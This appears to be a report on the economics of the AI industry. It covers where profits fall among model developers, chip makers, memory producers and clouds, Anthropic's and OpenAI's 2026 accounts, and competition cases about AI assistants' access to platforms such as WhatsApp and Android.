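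Demirer and colleagues suggest two other explanations for the low use of open models. Test scores may miss real differences in quality, or customers may worry about privacy, support and unfamiliar brands. Rents from a trusted name may last longer than rents from reliability, which end once a follower becomes as reliable.

Many customers don't buy the best model. In December 2025, 90% of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index where the best scored over 0.7. Programmers used higher-scoring models than translators did. A developer that has fallen behind can therefore still find customers for simpler work, although it may have to compete with many others on price.

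### What could stop followers from catching up

The developer with the best AI model could widen its lead by using that model to speed up its research and build the next one faster than competitors can, a feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe. In late 2024, they cited Google's statement that AI generated over a quarter of the company's new code. The share of new code generated by AI has since grown across the industry.

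If one firm is six months ahead of a rival and both improve at the same rate, the gap stays at six months. If the leader's tools then make its research 25% faster than the rival's, after two years the gap doubles to a year's worth of progress. It would grow faster still if each improvement increased the leader's speed advantage. Korinek and Vipra add that this depends on further progress not becoming too difficult too quickly.

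Competing developers can pay to use the leader's models in their own research, so the leader gains most from models it withholds. Withholding a model means losing the income from selling access to it, which is worthwhile only if the model would earn more in research or in the developer's own products. Giving access to selected customers sacrifices less income. OpenAI let companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before its public release, which gave them a head start over competitors. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring developers to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools, though they acknowledge that openness can conflict with safety.

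Withholding a model also prevents distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had used its models in this way. If followers depend on distillation, their low training costs partly reflect work that the leader paid for, and catching up without it would cost more. Contracts already forbid customers to train competing models on a developer's output, but the developer has to detect violations. The developer can also make imitation harder by hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning models. Each restriction makes the product somewhat less useful to honest customers.

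Followers would also struggle if customers began to pay only for the best model. That could happen in work where the user with a slightly better model takes all the gains, such as trading shares or finding security flaws before an attacker does. Evidence from OpenRouter suggests that most work isn't like that yet. Even if that changed, several developers could keep competing for first place, so the result might be an oligopoly without cheaper followers rather than a monopoly.

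The followers also need money to build their models, and selling access to an open-weight model may not cover the cost. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, and Korinek and Vipra think it had little choice at first, since its early models were not good enough to sell. Other developers may publish weights to attract users and outside improvements, but publishing also helps their rivals. If developers stopped publishing weights, the models already downloaded would limit prices only for work that did not need a newer model.

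## Where profits fall in the AI supply chain

If competitors can match a leading model within a year or so, its developer may not keep much of what customers pay for it. The developer also has to buy computing power, and some of the companies that supply it are much harder to replace than the developer. These suppliers may control a bottleneck, which is an input or point of access that rivals or customers need and cannot readily replace.

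### Complementary assets

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often earn less from a product than other firms do. One of his examples was EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and repairs as well as the machine, and General Electric already had a large sales and service network. EMI left the scanner business within about eight years.

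Teece's explanation depends partly on appropriability, which is how well patents, secrecy or technical difficulty stop others from copying an innovation. It also depends on complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to bring an innovation to customers, such as factories or service engineers. When copying is easy and a complementary asset is scarce, the asset's owner collects most of the profit.

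Suppose an AI service is worth $100 to a customer and needs a chip, a data centre and a model, each of which costs $10 to supply. Other suppliers would sell each input at cost, but their versions are worse or more expensive to use.

| Input | Loss from using the next-best supplier | Most the owner can charge | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $40 | $50 | $40 |
| Data centre | $5 | $15 | $5 |
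| Model | $8 | $18 | $8 |

The customer pays $83 and keeps $17. The service would be worthless without a model, but the developer's profit is only $8 because there is a good substitute. If a better rival chip cut the loss in the first row to $5, the chip maker's profit would fall by $35. The customer would gain that $35, because the data centre and the model would be as easy to replace as before.

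This reasoning no longer determines how the surplus is divided when several inputs have no substitute, since each owner could demand all of it. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot studied that case in 1838. In a simple version, n owners set their prices separately, production costs nothing, and customers buy 100 − P units when the inputs' combined price is P. Each owner earns the most by charging half the difference between 100 and the sum of the others' prices. When they all do this, each charges 100/(n + 1).

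| Separate owners | Price each charges | Total price | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |

When four monopolists along a supply chain each set their own price, customers pay more than they would if a single monopolist owned the whole chain, and the four together earn less than that monopolist would. Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the memory makers therefore have a reason to negotiate quantities and long contracts with each other instead of posting prices.

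In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's ideas to generative AI. They expect patents and secrecy to give model developers little lasting protection, but think control of complementary assets will leave the market highly concentrated. The main assets are large stores of private data and the computing power to train and run models. Early success brings others, including expertise in AI safety, influence over the tests that rank models, and data from users. Newcomers would end up making applications, as they did on smartphones.

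Azoulay and colleagues point out that Google, Meta and Amazon all grew using technologies their competitors understood. A few firms also dominated personal computers and disk drives while performance improved rapidly and costs fell, so rapid progress in AI does not guarantee open competition. They think governments could help by splitting up the key assets or forcing owners to share them, but expect strong political opposition. Otherwise, they hope for a "rogue" giant such as Meta, which might give models away to weaken its rivals.

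Anthropic doesn't fit this prediction well. It started in 2021 without its own cloud or chips, yet the owners of computing power competed to supply and finance it, and by 2026 it was selling more than OpenAI. But the prediction was about entry, and a newcomer can enter a market and still pay most of its revenue to suppliers.

### One dollar of spending

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. The table shows where those 58 cents go, starting with a cloud company that buys Nvidia chips. The profit rates for the developer, Nvidia, memory and manufacturing are actual rates from that autumn, but the cloud company's costs and the split among Nvidia's suppliers are assumptions. All figures are in cents.

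| Layer | Receives | Pays suppliers in the chain | Other costs | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 100 | 58 | 45 | −3 |
| Cloud | 58 | 35 | 11 | 12 |
| Nvidia | 35 | 7 | 5 | 23 |
| Memory maker | 4 | – | 1 | 3 |
| Chip manufacturer | 3 | – | 1 | 2 |

Nvidia earns almost twice as much as the cloud company here, and the developer loses money. If the developer used Google's or Amazon's own chips in their clouds, as Anthropic often does, Nvidia would get nothing and the cloud's owner could keep some of what Nvidia earns now.

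Cloud companies buy chips years before the revenue from them arrives, a delay the table leaves out. Nvidia reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in their latest quarter. Much of the money spent on its chips came from the cloud companies' other businesses and from lenders. If AI customers never spend enough to cover the cost of the chips, Nvidia's profit will have come from the cloud companies' investors.

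### Margins by layer

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in that quarter. TSMC's was 66.4% in the third quarter, with an operating margin of 58.7% (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $63 billion). The table adds older figures for cloud companies, carriers and platforms, taken from their own accounts.

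| Company | Period | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix (memory) | Q3 2026 | – | 80% |
| Nvidia (chip design) | Quarter to October 2026 | 75% | 67% |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | Q3 2026 | 66% | 59% |
| Amazon Web Services (cloud) | Q3 2025 | – | 35% |
| CoreWeave (cloud) | Q3 2025 | – | 4% |
| Anthropic (models) | Q3 2026 | – | −3% |
| Meta (platform) | 2024 | 82% | 42% |
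| Alphabet (platform) | 2024 | 58% | 32% |
| Charter (cable) | 2024 | – | 24% |
| Verizon (telephone and mobile) | 2024 | – | 21% |

The most profitable suppliers of AI hardware have much higher operating margins than the platforms, which have higher margins than the carriers. Nvidia's is 67%, for example, and Charter's is 24%. Operating margin leaves out the cost of capital, so it overstates the profitability of companies that need expensive networks or factories. Charter has to earn a return on cables to tens of millions of homes, while Nvidia designs chips and pays others to make them, so the difference in their profitability is even larger than the difference in their margins.

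An irreplaceable supplier does not necessarily earn the highest margin. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, but its operating margin was about 32% in 2024. It sells those machines to only a handful of customers and depends on them almost as much as they depend on it.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, appeared on 26 October and covered results to the end of June. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amendment of 2 November, which added the third quarter. The table is in billions of dollars. Its first-quarter results are the half-year results minus those for the second quarter, and computing costs are split between those quarters using a ratio from the research firm Sacra.

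| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 | −35% |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 | −3% |

In its filing, Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. It says the short-term computing power costs significantly more than similar capacity on multi-year contracts. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of $1.4 billion. Its preferred measure, which also excludes pay in shares, gives a margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

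A temporary discount on computing power may have inflated Anthropic's second-quarter profit. Analytics Drift's newsletter *Today's signal* relays a disclosure by SpaceX that Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power but got a reduced rate in May and June. A 39% discount in those two months would account for the whole profit if Anthropic recorded the saving in those months rather than spreading it over the contract.

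Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the loss to the company's rising share value, which increased the recorded cost of notes that convert into shares. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

Anthropic's spending on serving customers is harder to determine. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half, which would make the gross margin about 85%. It also puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but the filing's total for all computing and infrastructure was only $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), so the $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay and other costs.

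If the $2.4 billion is all computing, about $6.5 billion was left for research and everything else. If all computing spending had instead gone to serving customers, 45% of revenue would have remained. The share of revenue left after paying for the computing that customers used is therefore between 45% and 85%. The exact share depends on accounting choices, such as whether the cost of answering free Claude users counts as a cost of sales or as marketing.

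### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but it shared third-quarter results with investors in November. Its revenue was about $10 billion, up almost 50% from the second quarter, and its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. On these figures, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue.

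Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI's method records $80 of revenue. If the remaining costs are $60, the profit is $20 under both methods, but the margin is 20% under Anthropic's and 25% under OpenAI's. Anthropic's lead in revenue is therefore probably smaller than $7 billion on a common basis, though the accounting difference cannot explain OpenAI's much larger loss.

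OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, a supplier that was also a large shareholder, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

### Long commitments and short contracts

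By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments outside that total.

In June, Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that it had not yet delivered. The company's own commitments are more than 80 times that amount. Kahn reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses paying for what they used.

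The commitments run for up to two decades, so they are less alarming than the total suggests. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would cost about $45 billion a year, and Anthropic was already spending at an annual rate of $39 billion in the third quarter. But the payments will probably be uneven, and a developer that lost its customers in the third year would still owe the rest. The $146.6 billion Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September would cover a few bad years, but not 20.

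This imbalance favours suppliers, whose income is more secure than the developer's. Anthropic is trying to correct it by offering discounted tokens to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. Still, a $100 billion contract protects a supplier only as long as the developer can pay. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers would have to find other customers for their data centres, probably when other developers were also cutting back.

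### A margin that pays for the next model

In a 2025 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a developer that spends $100 million to train a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion to train a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. That year it spends $10 billion on a third. Each of the first two models earns twice what it cost to train, but the company's annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million and then to $8 billion.

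Each model, taken alone, seems to earn this developer a rent, because few investors need to double their money in a year. Whether the margin is really a rent depends on how long customers would stay if the developer stopped training new models. If they would leave within months for a better model, training a successor is a cost of staying in business, like replacing a worn-out printing press, and the margin is a quasi-rent. If most would stay for years, the developer could stop spending on training and keep the margin, which would then be a rent from switching costs or from its brand.

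No leading developer has stopped, so nobody has run this test. Anthropic's filing does show that competition is pushing down its prices. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3% of what revenue would otherwise have been. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively. Existing customers spend about nine times as much with Anthropic as they did a year ago, but that is better evidence that their use has grown than that they couldn't leave.

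Developers may be competing away much of the rent they hope to earn, as in Tullock's contest. But in the race to train models, their main input is chips from Nvidia, which has an operating margin of 67%. A good part of the rent therefore goes to Nvidia's shareholders instead of being used up.

### Nvidia and its rivals

Nvidia's profit is partly a return on earlier research. In 2007, years before there was much demand for AI, the company released CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips for general calculation. Other chip designers lost money on similar investments. The British start-up Graphcore raised about $700 million and was sold to SoftBank in 2024, reportedly for less than it had raised.

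Nvidia spent roughly $60 billion on research from its founding in 1993 to January 2025, according to its annual reports. Its operating profit in the latest quarter alone was larger. Even if the research total is doubled to allow for interest, two quarters of profit at that rate would repay it. The calculation should also include the losses of failed competitors, but these would have to be enormous for Nvidia's profits to amount to only an ordinary return on investment.

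Nvidia does not seem to need the money to develop its next generation of chips either. Its total operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, while it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI spend their gross profit on the next model, but Nvidia can pay for its next chip and have most of the money left.

Nvidia has been expanding fast rather than restricting supply as a monopolist would. Its revenue doubled in a year, and its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The $390 billion equals more than three years of its current production costs. Nvidia would still owe much of it if demand collapsed, so some of its profit margin compensates for that risk. Those orders may also leave less manufacturing capacity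 for competitors.

The shortage probably explains part of the margin. In the year to January 2020, well before the boom, Nvidia had a gross margin of 62% and an operating margin of 26%. But scarce factory space and memory would make any good AI chip expensive, so they don't explain why Nvidia keeps so much more of the price than AMD. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's gross margin was 73% and AMD's was 52%, though the comparison is rough because AMD also sells ordinary processors. Most of the gap is probably a rent from Nvidia's lead in chip design, networking and software.

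Large customers have been trying to reduce that rent. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs and agreed in October 2025 to supply Anthropic with up to a million of them. Amazon built a large cluster of its Trainium chips for Anthropic. Anthropic now runs Claude on both and on Nvidia's chips, so its software no longer ties it to one supplier. OpenAI agreed in the same month to buy AMD chips that would use six gigawatts of power. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if it met certain targets. Those terms suggest how much a rival must offer even a very capable customer to take on the cost of supporting a second type of chip.

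These alternatives had not lowered Nvidia's gross margin by October 2026, when it was slightly higher than a year before. Rivals that are short of capacity put little pressure on Nvidia's prices. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the next quarter. Competition could cause such a fall, but so could higher memory prices or the early production costs of its new Vera Rubin systems.

### Manufacturing and memory

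A customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to TPUs still depends on TSMC, which makes both. TSMC's operating margin has risen from about 51% to 59% in a year. Its gross margin slipped from the previous quarter as it shipped more chips from its newest production process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). New processes usually cost more per chip at first.

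TSMC could probably charge more, because customers compete for its capacity and the price of a finished Nvidia chip could cover a much higher manufacturing charge. But very high prices would encourage customers to pay Intel or Samsung to catch up, and TSMC needs those customers to keep designing chips for its factories. TSMC plans to invest up to $64 billion, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026). Much of its margin has to repay such investments, although the increase in margin over the past year looks more like a rent from scarce capacity.

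Memory is the clearest case of a rent. SK hynix's revenue rose 328% in a year and its operating profit rose 632% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). With the operating margin now at 80%, those growth rates imply that it was about 47% a year earlier and that 90% of the additional revenue became profit. If output and costs stayed the same, prices could fall by about 60% before the margin returned to 47%. In 2023 the company made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won because the industry had too much capacity. Investors in memory factories need good years to make up for such losses, but they don't need an 80% margin for long.

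New factories would normally end such a shortage. On its October earnings call, SK hynix said that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply and that it had effectively sold all its capacity for the main types of memory until 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). It plans to increase investment sharply in 2027 and open a large new plant, but expects the shortage to last until 2030. Managers argued that new factories add less supply than they used to, because advanced memory takes more processing for each unit of storage. They were speaking to investors, who would welcome continued high prices.

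Long contracts could also make the rent last. SK hynix has signed agreements, usually for five years, with 14 large customers, covering more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts include deposits and keep the price within an agreed range. The range protects customers from further price rises, but it may also oblige them to pay shortage prices after the shortage ends. The contracts also let SK hynix build new plants with less exposure to another slump like the one in 2023.

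There are only three large memory producers, so if all of them held back supply, the result could look much like a shortage. Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million respectively. That history is a reason to watch how quickly the producers expand. SK hynix's plans for 2027 suggest it is trying to sell more, and a sudden rise in demand may be enough to explain the prices.

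### Clouds

The $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term computing is direct evidence that owners of scarce capacity can charge extra. If long contracts would have cost a third less, about $1.7 billion of that was a premium for immediate access to chips. The companies that collected the premium had taken a risk by buying early, and it should shrink as more data centres open. Anthropic intends to replace the short-term capacity partly with its own dedicated infrastructure.

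Developers have made themselves harder to exploit by buying from several clouds. Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft together, and also uses smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda. The commitment to Google's cloud is about $121.3 billion, or 14% of the $895.4 billion total. OpenAI depended almost entirely on Microsoft at first. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and within a week OpenAI had signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon.

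New suppliers have also entered, which would be difficult if the established clouds controlled a bottleneck. SpaceX became a major supplier within months of buying xAI. CoreWeave grew from almost nothing, but its operating profit in the third quarter of 2025 was only 4% of revenue, less than the interest on its debts. Renting out Nvidia chips is much less profitable than designing them.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have advantages that CoreWeave lacks, including cheap finance and, to differing degrees, their own chips. A cloud provider that designs its own chips avoids Nvidia's markup and can keep the saving or use it to win customers. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so they gain if it becomes profitable, even at the expense of their cloud businesses. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes an Amazon filing that records "upward adjustments of approximately $50.5 billion" in the second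 quarter of 2026, apparently to the value of its Anthropic investment. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion.

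## Control over access to users

An AI developer needs a way to reach customers as well as chips to serve them. Many people use an AI assistant on a phone or in an office program that another company controls, and that company often has its own assistant to promote.

A company is vertically integrated when it operates at two or more stages of the same supply chain. Google, for example, supplies both the Android operating system and the Gemini assistant that runs on it. Self-preferencing means favouring one's own product on a service that rivals also use, for instance by letting a spoken command wake only Gemini. Foreclosure goes further, in that the integrated company denies or worsens rivals' access to a bottleneck to weaken them in another market.

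Integration can also benefit customers. It removes one of the separate markups in Cournot's chain of monopolists, and an assistant that works closely with a phone's calendar and maps is more useful than one that doesn't.

### The single monopoly profit

Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago doubted that a monopolist would gain from foreclosure, arguing that it can collect its profit only once. Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) popularised this objection.

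Suppose one company supplies the only phone operating system, at a cost of $10 per user. Several firms can supply an assistant for $20, and competition keeps the price there. People would pay $100 for a phone system with an assistant and nothing for either alone. If the company admits outside assistants, it can charge $80 for the system and make $70 per user. If it bans them and sells the system with its own assistant for $100, it spends $30 on the two and again makes $70. If the outside assistants are worth $15 more to users than its own, the company does better to admit them, because it can then charge $95 for the system.

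This reasoning fails when the company cannot collect its profit at the bottleneck. A regulator may cap the price there, or the company may have built its business on giving the service away, as Meta did with WhatsApp.

Economies of scale can also make exclusion profitable, as the economist Michael Whinston showed in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990). Suppose a rival assistant earns $10 a year per user and has annual fixed costs of $400 million, so it needs 40 million users to break even. It could win 30 million inside a popular messaging app and 25 million elsewhere. If the app's owner shuts it out, it is left with 25 million and closes. The owner's assistant then has one fewer competitor everywhere, even among people who never used the app, an advantage the owner could not have gained by charging a fee inside the app.

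An outside product may also threaten the bottleneck. Microsoft feared in the 1990s that programmers would write for Netscape's browser instead of Windows, which would have made it easier for users to leave Windows. An assistant that begins as an app on an Android phone could likewise answer questions that people now type into Google. The bottleneck's owner might then give up some profit now to protect larger profits later.

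### A model of foreclosure through inference

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a developer that sells access to its AI model and also competes with the applications built on it. The developer first sets the price of access and the quality of service that its own application and each rival will get. Rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter. Those that enter choose how much effort to put into their software and what to charge, and customers then pick an application.

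A margin squeeze works through prices, but the developer can also hurt its rivals without changing any price. It can answer their requests more slowly, limit how many they send or how much text each one contains, or keep some features for itself. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did this to hurt rivals or because of an ordinary shortage of chips.

In the model, the developer gives its own application better service than its rivals when

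αmS(1 − S + s) > prη/q

The left side is the profit from winning customers, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the developer's profit on each customer of its own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's. The right side is the income from selling access that the developer loses when rivals leave, where p is the price of access, r is the chance that a rival enters, q is the quality of service it gets, and η is the percentage by which the number of active rivals falls when that quality drops by 1%.

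Suppose a developer makes $10 a month on each subscriber to its own coding tool and $6 on each of the 10 million subscribers to rival tools that use its model. If it slows the rival tools down and a million of their subscribers switch to its own, it makes an extra $4 million a month. The other 9 million still bring in $54 million a month if the rival tools keep using its model. If the rivals move 5% of that business to another developer's model, the first developer loses $2.7 million a month but still comes out ahead. If they move 20%, it loses $10.8 million and would have made more by not slowing them down.

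Competition between AI models is therefore the main protection, but Besanson's economic model leaves most of it out. It assumes a single developer and identical rivals, and represents the rivals' option of switching to another AI model by a single parameter, η. Besanson accepts that software for routing requests between AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate, and leaves competition between several developers to future work.

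Besanson also estimates how much worse a service each company would give its rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and puts Google highest at about 0.27 and OpenAI at 0.20. These numbers don't follow from the formula. In the baseline case, the gap in service equals the left side of the formula minus the right. With the values given for Google (α of 0.80, m of 0.40 and 20 rivals), the left side cannot exceed 0.084, whatever the market shares. The ranking also depends heavily on how many products a company owns, which is not in the formula. The formula is a useful guide to what regulators should measure, but the estimates are not evidence that any company discriminates.

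In a two-period extension of the model, the developer first treats rivals well so that they build their products around its AI model, then worsens their service by as much as the cost of leaving allows. This is Wu's sequence of generosity and extraction, with a testable prediction about timing. The cost of leaving can be real. Brookings reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed access to GPT-3.5.

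There is little evidence so far that AI companies favour their own applications over rivals that use their models. Software developers complained in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a shortage of capacity or a change in what customers were asking could look the same, and found no public evidence by April that Anthropic favoured its own Claude Code over rival coding tools. An auditor would have to send identical requests through an AI company's own application and its API for months to detect such favouritism.

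### Routes into AI

Companies that already control access to users can put an AI assistant in front of them in several ways. The figures come mostly from Besanson and date from early 2026.

| Route | Reach | Assistant or AI feature |
|---|---|---|
| Phone operating system | Android, about 73% of phones worldwide | Gemini |
| Browser | Chrome, about 68% of use | Gemini |
| Search | Google, about 90% of searches | AI Overviews, over 2 billion monthly users |
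| Office software | Microsoft 365, 450 million paid business seats | Copilot |
| Messaging | WhatsApp, over 3 billion monthly users | Meta AI |

Companies that control access to users also sell placement. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung since January to install Gemini on its phones. Judge Mehta's ban on exclusive search contracts also covers Gemini, so Google can pay for placement but not to exclude rivals.

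In January 2026, Apple chose Gemini to power a new version of Siri, its assistant. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year, whereas Google was paying Apple $20 billion a year for search. The two deals aren't equivalent, since Google earns advertising revenue from the searches and Apple keeps its own name on Siri. But they suggest that a company may have to pay far more for access to a billion users than for the use of a very good model.

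Cloud companies can use discounts to bundle AI models with their other services. A business often promises to spend a minimum amount with one cloud company in return for lower prices. If it has promised Amazon $10 million and used only $8 million, it can spend the rest, which it already owes, on a model from Amazon's catalogue. Buying the model directly from its developer would cost extra. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, wants the European Commission to consider regulating these catalogues, according to *AI agents*, a summary of the authority's July 2026 opinion.

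Bundling can also raise prices directly. Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans for households and in Australia raised the price of the personal plan by 45%, from A$109 to A$159 a year. Australia's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had hidden a plan without Copilot, at the old price, from about 2.7 million subscribers, who saw it only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds. The case is about consumer protection and does not require proof of market power, but few companies could have charged so many existing customers for an addition they hadn't asked for.

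### Competition cases

WhatsApp is the clearest case of alleged foreclosure in AI. Until January 2026, people could use it to talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke (Ribera 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban every general-purpose assistant except its own. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December 2025, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee.

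On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. Its provisional view is that Meta dominates messaging in Europe and that the fee amounted to another ban (European Commission 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). This was only its second emergency order under rules dating from 2003. The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, June 2029. Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI would get for free a product that many European companies pay for (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

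Meta has a point about the price, since access that used to be free may still have value. But a fee that no rival can afford brings in no money. If the Commission is right that the fee was that high, Meta expected to gain from the rivals' absence, which should not happen under the Chicago argument. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission also rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that they strained its systems, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. ChatGPT could manage without WhatsApp, but Luzia has no comparable audience elsewhere, so it is closer to the excluded rival in Whinston's argument.

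On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted binding measures on Android under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. The measures are meant to give rival assistants the same access to Android as Google's Gemini has, according to *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). They cover 11 functions, including voice activation and the ability to act inside other apps, and most must be part of Android by 1 August 2027, as BTW Media reports. A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including chatbots that search the web. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that Google will run the certification scheme for five of the Android functions, so rivals will still need its approval. A separate DMA case, over whether Google favours its own services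 in search results, was unresolved in July 2026.

Neither decision regulates the AI developers. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the Commission recently decided not to extend the DMA to generative AI services. They want American and European law to bar AI developers from discriminating against customers that compete with them, as earlier laws did for railways and telephone companies.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has new powers over companies with "strategic market status". In October 2025 it gave that status to Google in search and to Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search decision covers Google's AI Overviews but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed that publishers should be able to keep their pages out of AI Overviews without removing them from ordinary search results. Its cloud inquiry, which ended in July 2025, found that Microsoft's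 licences made its software more expensive to run on rival clouds.

In the United States, xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over the integration of ChatGPT into Siri, where it was then the only outside chatbot. That autumn, a judge declined to dismiss the case.

A Federal Trade Commission staff report of January 2025 examined the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return they received shares in the developers and, in some cases, part of their revenue, rights to be consulted or a degree of exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud. Some of the cloud companies also saw confidential technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for the developers to change clouds and for others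 to obtain chips and engineers, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Britain's competition authority looked at the same three partnerships and did not open a full merger investigation into any of them.

Concern about the difficulty of switching cloud providers has faded now that OpenAI and Anthropic both buy from several. Concern about information flowing from AI developers to their cloud providers is harder to dismiss, because Google and Microsoft sell assistants that compete with those of the developers they part-own.

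### Personal agents as a gateway

An agent that carries out tasks could itself become a bottleneck. In *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish foreclosure of agents, for example by the owner of an operating system, from foreclosure by agents that steer what people buy. They think the DMA is well suited to the near-term problems. It already requires the owner of a designated operating system to let users remove a pre-installed agent, unless the agent is essential.

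The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is more worried about agents themselves. Its November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, argues that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) explains why. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released agents for consumers. Each company hopes that people will shop, book holidays, read the news and deal with government through its assistant instead of dozens of apps. A company whose agent became dominant could charge merchants high commissions, favour advertisers and use what it knows about each person to set prices. Google and Microsoft start with an advantage. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft ones, many of which supply their owner's assistant with data or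 steer people towards it.

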